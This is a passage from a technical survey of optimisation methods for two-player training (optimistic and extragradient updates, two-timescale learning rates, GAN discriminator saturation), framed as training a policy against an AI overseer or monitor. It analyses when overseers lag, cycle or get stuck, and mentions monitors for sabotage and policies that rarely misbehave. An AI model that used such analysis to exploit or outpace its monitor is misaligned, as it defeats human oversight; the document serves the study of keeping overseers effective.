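De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, worked out exactly how fast optimistic updates converge. On xy with step size η = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per step, so about 60% of it is left after 100 steps. Larger steps can be much faster. Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, found that η = 0.5 is the fastest choice on xy, and that optimistic updates stop converging at η = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

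When the models have many parameters, some pairs of parameters affect each other more strongly than others. The strongest interaction limits how large η can be, and the weakest one determines how long convergence takes. De Montbrun and Renault proved that when η is within this limit, the last iterate reaches an equilibrium of any bilinear game, from any starting point.

### Optimism in GAN training

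*Training GANs with Optimism* did much to interest GAN researchers in these updates. Its main theorem, which is weaker than the later results, shows that on a bilinear game with a small enough learning rate η, the last iterate of optimistic training ends up close to the set of equilibria, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to the square root of η. This was surprising at the time because plain gradient training was known to diverge on the same games.

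In the simplest experiment, a generator must learn the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution against a linear discriminator. The payoff is bilinear, and gradient training circled the true mean of (3, 4) while optimistic training reached it. Daskalakis and colleagues then tried several standard remedies on plain gradient training, including momentum, a WGAN-style gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps. Each could narrow the cycle, with extra discriminator steps narrowing it most, but none eliminated it.

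They next trained GANs on 40,000 artificial DNA sequences, each six letters long. They had generated the sequences from a known distribution, so they could measure exactly how far each generator was from it. They trained 50 networks for each combination of update rule and learning rate. When they picked the networks with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, optimistic training came closer to the true distribution than plain gradient training with or without momentum or adaptive steps. When they used the networks from the end of training instead, Optimistic Adam, an optimistic version of the standard Adam optimiser, did best. It also beat ordinary Adam on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by an automatic measure of image quality.

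In both tasks, optimism worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with the usual five. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this. Optimism relies on the other model's next move resembling its last one, and a discriminator that takes five steps between generator steps is harder to predict. This is a problem for oversight, because giving the overseer extra steps is the most obvious way to keep it close to its best response.

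These experiments show that the update helps on real networks, but they don't show that cycling had been holding the networks back. In the image experiment, the better scores could also have come from faster learning.

### Other ways to damp the cycle

Ordinary momentum adds part of a model's last move to its next one, and negative momentum subtracts it. According to Zhang and Yu, simultaneous updates with momentum never converge on bilinear games, but alternating updates can if at least one model's momentum is negative. *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (2020) shows that plain, optimistic and momentum updates are special cases of one formula that has one setting for momentum and another for extrapolation.

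Lookahead lets the models take several ordinary steps and then moves them part of the way back to where they began. On xy, the ordinary steps follow an arc around the equilibrium, and the straight line between the ends of the arc passes closer to the equilibrium. After ten simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium is 1.05 times its starting value, but moving halfway back reduces it to 0.90 times. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2021) uses a continuous-time model to show that lookahead with two or three steps converges on bilinear games, even though GDA alone diverges.

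Parameter averaging means deploying a running average of a model's recent parameters. It usually doesn't change how the two models train, so they may keep circling while the average stays near the centre of the cycle. The theory doesn't cover neural networks, but researchers who trained an attacker model against a defender measured a gain from averaging.

A pull towards a reference model, already common in language-model training, damps both models' oscillations but also changes where they settle. Suppose the reference policy is overconfident (x = 1), the reference overseer has y = 0, and each model is pulled towards its reference with strength 0.5. On xy, training then converges to x = 0.2 and y = 0.4. The policy keeps a fifth of the reference model's fault, and the overseer keeps penalising it without reducing it further.

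Replaying past opponents targets forgetting more directly. Developers save earlier policies and keep training the overseer on them along with the current one. The purest form is fictitious play, in which each player gives its best response to the whole history of the other's play. In finite zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Anagnostides and Penna object that applying fictitious play to GANs would mean storing millions of parameters at every step. An overseer that only reads outputs needs much less storage, because developers can save the old outputs and discard the models that produced them.

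On xy, however, replay makes things worse. If the overseer trains partly on a running average of past policies, it reacts late, and the two models spiral outward instead of circling, however small the steps are. Optimism does the reverse, giving the previous gradient a negative weight where replay gives past play a positive one. Replay fails here because this overseer has only one number, so it cannot penalise overconfidence and hedging at the same time. Replay should help when an overseer is large enough to penalise both faults at once and is forgetting one only because it no longer sees examples of it. A classifier that detects many unrelated kinds of sabotage is probably closer to this case. If the policy's faults are opposites, replay may only slow the overseer down.

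### Preference training of language models

Since 2025, researchers have used optimistic and extragradient updates to train language models on preferences. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies answer the same prompt and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. This aim makes sense when preferences are not transitive, for example when answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single score can represent such preferences, and training that keeps moving toward whichever answer beats the current one could cycle.

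Zhou and colleagues applied extragradient to this game. The game is symmetric, so one model can play both sides. Each update first takes a trial step from the current policy, then moves the current policy towards answers that do well against the trial version. A pull of strength β keeps the policy near a reference model. They proved that with exact updates, the last iterate converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the game that includes this pull.

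The experiments tested the extragradient method on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. A second copy of Gemma, trained on public preference data, acted as the judge. Training ran for ten epochs on prompts about safety, and the best two checkpoints of each method were compared. The best extragradient checkpoint beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best checkpoint of any other method. The most informative comparison is with a version that used the same kind of loss but left out the trial step. The extragradient policies beat that version in 56% to 58% of head-to-head comparisons. They won only 51% to 53% against magnetic preference optimisation, which relies on a pull towards a reference policy.

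The judge that scored these contests had also provided the training signal, so the win rates measure how well each method played the game, not whether its answers were better by an independent standard. In simulations with small games, the advantage over plain updates was largest when β was small and mostly disappeared when β was large, because a strong pull towards the reference model already damps much of the cycling. Extragradient also needs two rounds of samples for each update.

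The preferences were non-transitive. Magnetic preference optimisation beat the reference model slightly less often than an older method, Nash-MD, did, but it beat Nash-MD head to head. A developer who measured progress only against a fixed reference would have wrongly ranked Nash-MD higher.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the guarantees of earlier methods. ONPO, an optimistic method from 2025, is guaranteed to come within ε of equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε, but the guarantee covers only the average of all the policies produced in training.

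None of these experiments trained an overseer. The judge was frozen, and the two players were copies of one policy. This setup is closer to self-play debate than to a monitor trained against a policy.

### Where the guarantees stop

Most last-iterate theorems assume a bilinear or convex-concave payoff. Chavdarova and colleagues proved that optimistic GDA eventually converges on all "monotone" problems, which include every smooth convex-concave game. Neural networks fall outside this class. Hsieh and colleagues give a near-bilinear example in which a small extra term traps both optimistic and extragradient updates in a cycle, so even a small change to the payoff can remove the guarantee. The proof by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible answer, which no language model has.

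Noise also limits these methods. Real training estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, and Chavdarova and colleagues warn that methods that converge with exact gradients may fail to converge with estimates, even if the learning rate shrinks over time. On xy, the inward pull of optimism reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about η² per step, while random errors in the gradient increase it by an amount that is also proportional to η². Reducing the learning rate weakens both equally, so the models keep wandering around the equilibrium at a distance that depends on the noise. Larger batches help because they reduce the noise. A pull towards a reference model also helps, because its effect is proportional to η and so outweighs the noise when steps are small.

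Some optimistic methods can also take extremely long to converge. In optimistic multiplicative weights, each player has a probability for every action and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the action's past payoffs, with the latest round counted twice. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which this method is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds. They measured the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to their best responses.

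The delay comes from the players' memory of earlier rounds. Early in the game, one player accumulates strong evidence that its first action is better. When the other player changes strategy, the first player needs many rounds of contrary evidence before it reacts, and by then play has moved past the equilibrium. In one simulation, the probability of the first action came so close to 1 that the calculation required 1,000 digits. Optimistic GDA discards old evidence faster, and its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds in any game of a given size.

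In these slow games, the equilibrium gives one action a probability of only about δ. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) notes that the method's known convergence rate depends on the smallest probability the equilibrium gives to an action. This is a problem for oversight because the equilibrium may well involve a policy that rarely misbehaves or a monitor that rarely checks a particular place. Changing the method may avoid the problem, and *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) shows how to convert guarantees about averages into guarantees about the last iterate for some classes of games.

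### Stability without an advantage

Even when training settles, the overseer may be in a poor position. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compared where plain and optimistic GDA can settle when the learning rate is small. Leaving aside borderline cases like xy, plain GDA can settle at every local Nash equilibrium and at some points that are not equilibria. Optimistic GDA can settle at all of those points, and also at others that are not local Nash equilibria.

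For f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2, both methods converge to (0, 0) when the learning rates are equal and small. But if the policy stays at x = 0, the payoff is y²/2, so y = 0 is the overseer's worst reply. The overseer stays there because the policy adapts quickly and in effect answers last. Whenever the overseer moves to some y, the policy heads for x = −y, where the payoff is −y²/2, so the overseer loses by moving. Plain GDA leaves this point only if the overseer learns more than twice as fast as the policy.

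*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) combines the two ideas by giving the overseer a faster learning rate in extragradient. The method converges to points that meet necessary conditions for a local minimax point, including in cases like xy where plain GDA fails at any ratio of learning rates. Because these conditions are not sufficient, the overseer may still be able to improve with a small move from such a point, as Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) note in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*.

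Their own algorithm adds a direct check. After each gradient step, the overseer tries a random nearby alternative and switches to it if the payoff rises by more than a set margin. A slowly moving anchor also restrains the overseer to prevent cycling. If at least one suitable local minimax point exists and no zero-gradient point is degenerate, they proved that the method converges to a suitable point with probability 1. This is consistent with Letcher's impossibility results, because Letcher's games have no such point. However, the algorithm may have to restart from random places throughout the parameter space. The theorem guarantees a finite number of restarts, but that number could be very large for a neural network.

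The random check helps only the overseer, whereas extragradient and optimism treat the two models alike. Zhang and Yu showed that the speed of extragradient on bilinear games depends only on the product of the two learning rates, so multiplying the overseer's rate by ten and dividing the policy's by ten doesn't change it. Anagnostides and Penna found that optimistic GDA converges on these games even with a negative learning rate, when the policy is trained to raise the payoff and the overseer to lower it, the reverse of their usual goals. The two models still reach the same equilibrium at the same speed.

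## Does letting the overseer learn faster keep it ahead?

Optimistic and extragradient updates treat the overseer and the policy alike, so they can stop the two from cycling without helping the overseer. Unequal learning rates favour one side. If the overseer learns much faster than the policy, it should get close to its best response before the policy changes much. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on the same idea when they assumed the generator changes slowly.

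### How far behind the overseer runs

Let y* be the overseer's best response to the current policy, and suppose the overseer moves towards it at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

dy/dt = τ(y* − y)

While the policy changes, y* moves too. If it moves at a steady speed v, the gap g = y* − y follows

dg/dt = v − τg

The gap settles at v/τ, the speed of the target divided by τ, because it grows when it is below that value and shrinks when it is above. If the target moves one unit per unit of time and τ = 10, the overseer trails by 0.1 units. Doubling τ halves the gap, but the gap reaches zero only if the policy stops moving.

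The lag matters because the policy learns from the overseer it faces and not from the best one. Consider the payoff

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2

Like −x² + 5xy − y², it has a local minimax point at the origin that is not a local Nash equilibrium. The overseer's best response is y* = 2x, which makes the payoff 3x²/2. With very small steps, GDA follows

dx/dt = x − 2y

dy/dt = τ(2x − y)

The second line is the lag equation with y* = 2x. The system's matrix has rows (1, −2) and (2τ, −τ), so its trace is 1 − τ and its determinant is −τ + 4τ = 3τ. A linear system like this returns to the origin only if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. The determinant is always positive here, so the origin is stable only if τ > 1. If the overseer learns more slowly than the policy, the two models spiral outward, and if they learn at equal rates, they circle forever. At τ = 2 they spiral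 inward, and above about τ = 13.9 they approach the origin without circling. For very large τ the policy follows dx/dt = −3x, which is gradient descent on 3x²/2, as if the overseer always gave its best response.

The same calculation applies to any local minimax point where each model has one parameter. With a and c as the second derivatives of the payoff in x and y, the point is stable if τ > a/c. Since c is negative, a point with positive a is a strict local Nash equilibrium and is stable at every τ. When a is negative, the policy moves away from the point if the overseer is held fixed, so the overseer has to learn fast enough to reverse this.

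Faster learning does not help on f = xy. The system is then dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = τx. Its eigenvalues, ±i√τ, have no real part, so the models cycle around the equilibrium without approaching or leaving it, and a larger τ makes them cycle faster. The lag formula does not apply because a higher penalty is always better while the policy is overconfident, which leaves the overseer no best response to follow. If training starts at x = 1 and y = 0 with τ = 100, the penalty reaches 10 when the policy reaches 0, and the policy then continues to −1, as it would at equal rates.

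A cap on the penalty changes this. If y must stay between −1 and 1, it soon reaches 1 and stays there until the policy gets to x = 0. After that, the policy swings only between −0.1 and 0.1 (±1/√τ in general), although the overseer still swings between −1 and 1. The gradient penalty, which adds −γy²/2 to this payoff, works even better. It gives the overseer a best response, y* = x/γ, and makes the origin stable at every τ.

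### The two time-scale update rule

The best-known use of unequal rates comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where a critic that estimates future rewards can learn faster than the actor it advises. With x for the generator and y for the discriminator, the update at step n is

y(n+1) = y(n) + β(n) [g(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

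x(n+1) = x(n) + α(n) [h(x(n), y(n)) + noise]

Here g and h are the directions that improve each network's own loss, and β(n) and α(n) are the two learning rates. The losses do not have to be exact opposites. The convergence proof makes five assumptions:

- The gradients change smoothly, so that a small change in the parameters never changes them by more than a fixed multiple of its size. Networks built from ReLU units, a very common kind, break this assumption.
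- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough for each to have an infinite sum but fast enough for the squares to have a finite one. The ratio α(n)/β(n) must also go to zero, so τ grows without limit. For example, β(n) = n^(−0.6) and α(n) = n^(−0.9) give a τ of about 8 after 1,000 steps and 63 after a million.
- The noise averages to zero and has limited variance. Randomly chosen batches satisfy this if the gradients are bounded.
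- For each fixed generator, the discriminator has a stable resting point λ(x), which moves smoothly as x changes. A generator that always faces λ(x) has a stable resting point x* of its own.
- The parameters stay bounded. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, usually ensures this.

Under these assumptions, training converges to (x*, λ(x*)) with probability 1. Vivek Borkar proved the underlying theorem in 1997. The slow model disturbs the fast one a little at every step, but because α(n)/β(n) goes to zero, the disturbances eventually become too small to stop the fast model from settling near λ(x). The slow model then moves almost as if it always faced λ(x), which leads it to x*. For equal rates, Heusel and colleagues cite weaker results, in which training keeps returning to a region around the solution, but that region may be very large.

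The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The game xy violates it because the overseer has no resting point when x is not 0, and so does the Dirac-GAN that Mescheder and colleagues studied. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay as a remedy, which works like the −γy²/2 term above. Even when a resting point exists, it may jump. In the game with two attacks, f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y), the overseer's best response switches from one attack to the other as x passes 0, and small gradient steps cannot follow that jump, however frequent they are. A monitor could face the same problem if a small change in the policy replaced one kind of sabotage with a very different one.

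The experiments also depart from the second assumption. Each run used a single pair of learning rates, so τ stayed fixed instead of growing. Heusel and colleagues extend their argument to the Adam optimiser, which the experiments used, but only by assuming that the average squared gradient stays constant during training.

The full title of the paper says that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't imply this, as the game −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2 shows. For each fixed x the overseer settles at 2x, and a policy that always faces 2x settles at 0. With suitable learning rates all five assumptions hold, so training converges to the origin, which is not a local Nash equilibrium. The theorem shows that x* is stable while the discriminator keeps adapting, but doesn't show that it is stable against a fixed discriminator. When the two losses are exact opposites, a generator that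 faces λ(x) reduces its loss as measured after the discriminator responds, so, borderline cases aside, training ends at a local minimax point.

### The rates that worked best

Heusel and colleagues first tried the rule on the payoff (1 + x²)(100 − y²), with noise added to the gradients. Training diverged when both rates were 0.01 and converged slowly when both were 0.001. It converged fastest with a rate of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y, but it also converged with those rates swapped, as expected at a strict Nash equilibrium. Near the solution, the payoff curves a hundred times more sharply in x than in y, and updates to x become unstable above a rate of about 0.01. Much of the gain may therefore have come from matching each rate to the curvature in its variable rather than from letting one player follow the other.

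They then trained image generators and scored them by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which they introduced in the same paper. FID compares the averages and covariances of the features that a trained image classifier computes for generated and real images. Lower scores are better. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

| Network and images | Separate rates (discriminator, generator) | τ | FID | Single rate | FID |
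|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 0.00001, 0.0005 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 0.0005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, small photographs | 0.0001, 0.0005 | 0.2 | 36.9 | 0.0001 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, house numbers | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.00005 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 0.00005 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, small photographs | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 3 | 24.8 | 0.0001 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 20.5 |

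Separate learning rates gave better scores every time and varied less between runs. On images of faces and bedrooms, every DCGAN run with a single rate eventually diverged. In a small text experiment with WGAN-GP, separate rates reduced the distance between generated and real six-letter sequences from 0.77 to 0.74.

But in all four DCGAN experiments, the generator had the higher learning rate, by a factor of 5 to 50. On faces, the best setting kept the generator's rate at its single-rate value and cut the discriminator's to a fiftieth of that. In the WGAN-GP experiments, the discriminator had the higher rate but took one step per generator step, compared with five for images and ten for text in the single-rate runs. If taking five steps is roughly equivalent to a fivefold learning rate, the discriminator went from learning about 5 times as fast as the generator to 3 times as fast for images,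 and from about 10 times to 3 times for text. By this rough estimate, none of the improvements came from making the discriminator faster relative to the generator.

Heusel and colleagues argue that this does not contradict their theory. The theory requires the generator to disturb the discriminator only slightly, and the size of the disturbance also depends on the loss, the architecture, the optimiser and the strength of the gradients that reach the generator. In one run with equal learning rates, the discriminator's loss fell while the generator's rose. They recommend tuning each rate separately. Separate rates made no difference with BEGAN, a GAN whose training already keeps the two losses in a fixed proportion.

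This is a reasonable defence, but it means we can't use the scores to judge whether a faster overseer is better. They show that tuning two learning rates works better than tuning one, which is not surprising, since a search over pairs can include all the equal ones. For oversight, the ratio of learning rates is a poor measure of how closely the overseer follows the policy. An overseer with ten times the policy's learning rate may still fall far behind if small changes in parameters cause large changes in the policy's behaviour.

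### How large the ratio has to be

If τ grows without limit, the theory is almost as good as one could hope. Jin and colleagues proved that in this limit the stable points of GDA are exactly the local minimax points, apart from borderline cases in which the payoff is flat in some direction for the overseer. But they also proved that no fixed ratio works for every payoff. For example, if

f(x, y) = −kx²/2 + bxy − y²/2

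with b² > k > 0, the origin is a local minimax point, but GDA can settle there only if τ > k. Whatever ratio the developers choose, there is a payoff with a larger k.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that a point where both gradients are zero and the curvature is not degenerate is a strict local minimax point if and only if it is stable at every learning-rate ratio τ (overseer to policy) above some finite threshold τ*. The point has to be chosen before the ratio because τ* can differ from point to point. In one of their examples, with two parameters per model, τ* is 2. They also proved that if gradient descent-ascent can settle at a point that is not a strict local minimax point, it can no longer do so once τ is large enough. For example, in the game x² + 2xy + y²/2, the overseer gets stuck at its worst reply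 unless it learns more than twice as fast as the policy.

Fiez and Ratliff's threshold, τ*, is probably the closest existing result to the critical learning rate that AISI wants for debate, although self-play debate has no learning-rate ratio to adjust. They give an explicit formula for τ*, but it uses the second derivatives at the solution, which developers don't know before training reaches it. The result is also local, so it applies only when training is already close to the solution.

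They found no such threshold for GANs with a gradient penalty. Under common assumptions about the solution, training converges locally at any ratio if the learning rate is small enough. The ratio still affected performance when they trained GANs on small photographs and faces, and the best ratio depended on the strength of the penalty.

A guarantee that holds from any starting point needs stronger assumptions about the overseer. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) assumes that the payoff is strongly concave for the overseer, meaning it curves downward by at least μ in every direction. The policy's side can have any shape, as long as no gradient changes faster than ℓ. The learning rates depend on the condition number κ = ℓ/μ, which is large when the payoff curves sharply in some directions and only slightly in others.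 The theorem sets the overseer's learning rate to 1/ℓ and the policy's to 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ), so their ratio τ is 16(κ + 1)². That is about 1,900 for κ = 10 and 163,000 for κ = 100.

The lag formula is why κ appears squared. If the policy moves at speed s, the overseer's best response moves at a speed of at most κs. The payoff moves the overseer towards its best response at a rate of at least τμ, so the lag is at most κs/(τμ). This lag makes the policy's gradient wrong by up to ℓ times the lag, or κ²s/τ. The gradient has size s, so the error is a small part of it only if τ is well above κ².

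Lin and colleagues guarantee only that training passes through a policy where φ, the policy's score against its best overseer, is nearly flat. That policy may not be the final one, and the overseer may still be changing a lot when training reaches it. If the payoff is concave for the overseer but not strongly so, as in xy with a capped penalty, the required ratio grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error developers will accept, and the number of gradient computations grows in proportion to 1/ε⁶. Halving the error then takes a ratio 16 times as large and about 64 times as much computation.

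A large neural network is never strongly concave, because many changes to its parameters leave its outputs the same. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, uses a weaker assumption, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality:

½ |∇ᵧ f(x, y)|² ≥ μ (φ(x) − f(x, y))

The left side can be small only if the overseer is already close to its best possible payoff. The overseer may have many best responses, but it can't get stuck at a poor response.

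Ha proved that a fixed ratio of order κ² is both necessary and optimal for a guarantee that covers all such payoffs. If the ratio is a small enough fraction of κ², the models can circle indefinitely on some payoff. This happens even with exact gradients and when the policy's score against its best overseer is a simple bowl with one minimum. The policy in this example has only two parameters and the overseer five. Near a good solution, the required ratio can be much lower. Ha notes that Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that a ratio of order κ is enough there if the payoff is strongly concave for the overseer. In the one-parameter case, this follows from the threshold a/c, because a is at least −ℓ and c is at most −μ.

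When the ratio is above order κ², the number of steps in Ha's bound grows in proportion to it, even with exact gradients, because the policy takes smaller steps. Noise makes this worse, because an overseer that learns too fast for the policy can slow the correction of its own mistakes. A random error in the overseer's gradient pushes the overseer off course for a while, which pushes the policy off course too. The policy then takes longer to recover than it took to go wrong, by a factor of about τ/κ².

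Ha's theorem covers plain GDA with a fixed ratio and learning rates that never rise. Other methods can do better. For example, smoothed alternating GDA also ties the policy to a slowly moving average of its past parameters, and with exact gradients it needs a number of steps proportional to κ instead of κ².

Other recent theory mostly concerns payoffs that are easier than those of neural networks. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) shows that with noisy gradients and two learning rates, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k if the payoff is strongly convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) gives a bound for the last iterate when only one player has a strongly curved problem, and notes that extragradient or averaging gives stronger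 guarantees in such settings. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, study how the ratio of the learning rates affects convergence, including in games where each player is a distribution of strategies instead of a single one. All of these results still need an assumption about the shape of the overseer's problem, and nobody has shown that a language-model monitor or critic satisfies such an assumption.

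### Larger steps or more of them

Developers can make the overseer learn faster relative to the policy by raising the overseer's learning rate, lowering the policy's, or letting the overseer take several steps for each policy step. Jin and colleagues point out that when steps are very small, taking τ overseer steps per policy step has nearly the same effect as multiplying the overseer's learning rate by τ. The two methods differ at realistic step sizes.

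Suppose each overseer step closes 10% of the distance to the best response, and each policy step moves the best response by a distance d. With one overseer step per policy step, the overseer ends up trailing by 9d. With five it trails by 1.4d, and with ten by 0.5d. Multiplying the learning rate by five instead lets a single step close half the distance, which reduces the lag to d with no extra computation.

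So where a higher learning rate works, it takes less compute than extra steps. But the payoff usually curves more sharply in some directions than in others. If the original step already covered half the distance to the optimum in the sharpest direction, a step five times as large covers two and a half times that distance. The overseer ends up on the other side of the optimum, one and a half times as far away as it started, and repeated steps diverge. Five small steps avoid overshooting. They also let the overseer average over several batches of data, whereas one large step magnifies the noise in a single batch.

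Once the overseer's learning rate has reached its ceiling, a higher ratio either slows the policy's progress or requires more computation. For example, in the game −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2, if the overseer's learning rate is 0.1 and developers lower the policy's to get a ratio of 10, the distance to the solution halves about every 15 steps. Halving it takes about 220 steps at a ratio of 100, and about 2,300 at a ratio of 1,000. The overseer is already close to its best response at a ratio of 100, so raising the ratio further adds many steps for very little benefit.

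Developers could instead keep both learning rates at 0.1 and give the overseer 100 steps per policy step. The distance then halves after about two policy updates and 200 overseer updates, compared with about 220 of each when they slow the policy down. Needing fewer policy updates could save a lot of compute with language models, where each one often requires generating many long answers. This helps less when the overseer is itself a large model that reasons at length before each verdict, because it still needs about as many updates.

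Taking several overseer steps per policy update is an old practice in GAN training. According to Ha, Nouiehed and colleagues proved in 2019 that enough of these steps lead to an approximate solution under the PŁ inequality. Five steps is a common choice. The original WGAN-GP image code used it, and so did a language-model experiment on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other judges how likely each part is to be true. If an update takes the same compute for both models, moving from one overseer step to five triples the total compute per policy update.

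The WGAN-GP results suggest that extra discriminator steps are not always a good use of training time. Heusel and colleagues compared their runs by elapsed time, and one discriminator step per generator update, at three times the generator's learning rate, beat five steps at an equal rate. Taking fewer discriminator steps left time for more generator updates.

Extra overseer steps also need extra data. The overseer can reuse the policy's earlier outputs because the policy does not change between these steps. But if it trains repeatedly on a small set of outputs, it may memorise them instead of learning to recognise the faults they share. It would then look close to its best response on that data while missing the same faults in new outputs.

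## Can the overseer be too strong for the policy to learn from?

A faster-learning overseer stays closer to its best response, which makes the policy's gradient more accurate, but that gradient can be close to zero. If the overseer rejects everything the policy produces with equal confidence, the policy can't learn which outputs were closer to acceptable, and it stops improving. GAN researchers ran into this problem early.

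### A generator that is always caught

A discriminator usually computes a raw score s, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function:

D = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives D = 1/2, and a very negative score means the sample is almost certainly generated. In the original GAN payoff, the generator is trained to lower log(1 − D). The slope of this loss with respect to s has size D, which is 0.5 at s = 0 but only about 0.000045 at s = −10. The generator's update is proportional to this slope, so a generator whose samples all score around −10 learns almost nothing. If one sample in a batch of 100 scores 0 and the rest score −10, nearly the whole update comes from that sample.

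Goodfellow and colleagues expected this problem early in training, when generated samples are easy to spot, and suggested that the generator minimise −log D instead. The slope of that loss has size 1 − D, which is almost exactly 1 at s = −10. Minimising either loss raises the score, but −log D is steepest when the generator is doing badly.

The new loss has problems of its own, which Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out. Let p be the distribution of the real data and q the generator's. Against an ideal discriminator, a step on −log D is a step that lowers

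KL(q‖p) − 2 JSD(p, q)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p) over generated samples. It is very large when the generator produces things that rarely occur in the data, but it increases only slightly when the generator leaves out part of the data. The second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two distributions are, but it has the wrong sign, so it pushes them apart. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest that this is why GANs make convincing images but miss much of the variety in their training data.

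The updates can also become unstable. The gradient of −log D with respect to a sample is the slope of D divided by D, and both are close to zero when the discriminator is nearly perfect, so small errors in either can cause huge updates. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, each component of the update follows a Cauchy distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution with no finite variance. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so they also froze the generator of a DCGAN and kept training a discriminator against it. The generator's gradients grew quickly and became noisier, and updates that used them made the images clearly worse, except when the generator had already converged.

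### Why a perfect discriminator exists

Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error fell towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and made good images. If real and generated images had overlapped, even an ideal discriminator would often have been unsure. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps.

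Their explanation is geometric. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image with 12,288 pixel values can reach only a thin surface, of at most 100 dimensions, within the space of possible images. Real images probably also lie on a thin surface. Two such surfaces hardly overlap, just as two curves on a sheet of paper normally cross only at isolated points. A discriminator can be right everywhere except at the crossings, where the chance of drawing a sample is zero. This argument doesn't depend on the discriminator memorising the training images, though that is another way to reach high accuracy on them.

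Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator exists if the real and generated samples lie in two separate closed and bounded regions. They also proved it for surfaces that meet, under three conditions:

- Both surfaces are closed and have fewer dimensions than the space around them.
- Each distribution is spread continuously over its surface, with no probability concentrated on a smaller part such as a single point.
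- Where the surfaces meet, they cross cleanly instead of touching or running along each other. A tiny random shift of both surfaces ensures this with probability 1.

A perfect discriminator D has zero slope at almost every sample, so under the original loss it gives the generator no gradient to learn from. At generated samples, the slope is zero because D equals 0, its lowest possible value, and a smooth function has zero slope at a minimum. A nearly perfect discriminator gives the generator very little gradient. If D and its slope are together within ε of the ideal, the generator's gradient under the same loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's parameters affect its samples.

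Against a perfect discriminator, the distance between the surfaces doesn't affect the payoff. The payoff is 0, its maximum, whether the generator produces static or almost flawless photographs. It falls to −log 4 only when the generator matches the data distribution exactly, and it provides no gradient toward that match.

### Limiting how steep the overseer can be

One fix is to add random noise to both the real and the generated samples before passing them to the discriminator. The noise spreads both distributions over the whole space, so they overlap and the discriminator's gradient points generated samples towards nearby real ones. Developers can reduce the noise as training goes on. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that the generator's gradient must also be computed through noisy samples. Otherwise the generator can exploit discriminator errors that lie exactly on the surface formed by its noiseless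 outputs, which the discriminator's training does not penalize.

A more widely used repair replaces the payoff. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate it with a very small example. The real data lie evenly along a vertical line segment, and the generator produces an identical segment at a horizontal distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 for every θ except 0, so moving from θ = 1 to θ = 0.01 brings no improvement at all. The Wasserstein distance is simply |θ|, so every move towards the data lowers it. It can be written as

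W = max over f of E[f(real sample)] − E[f(generated sample)]

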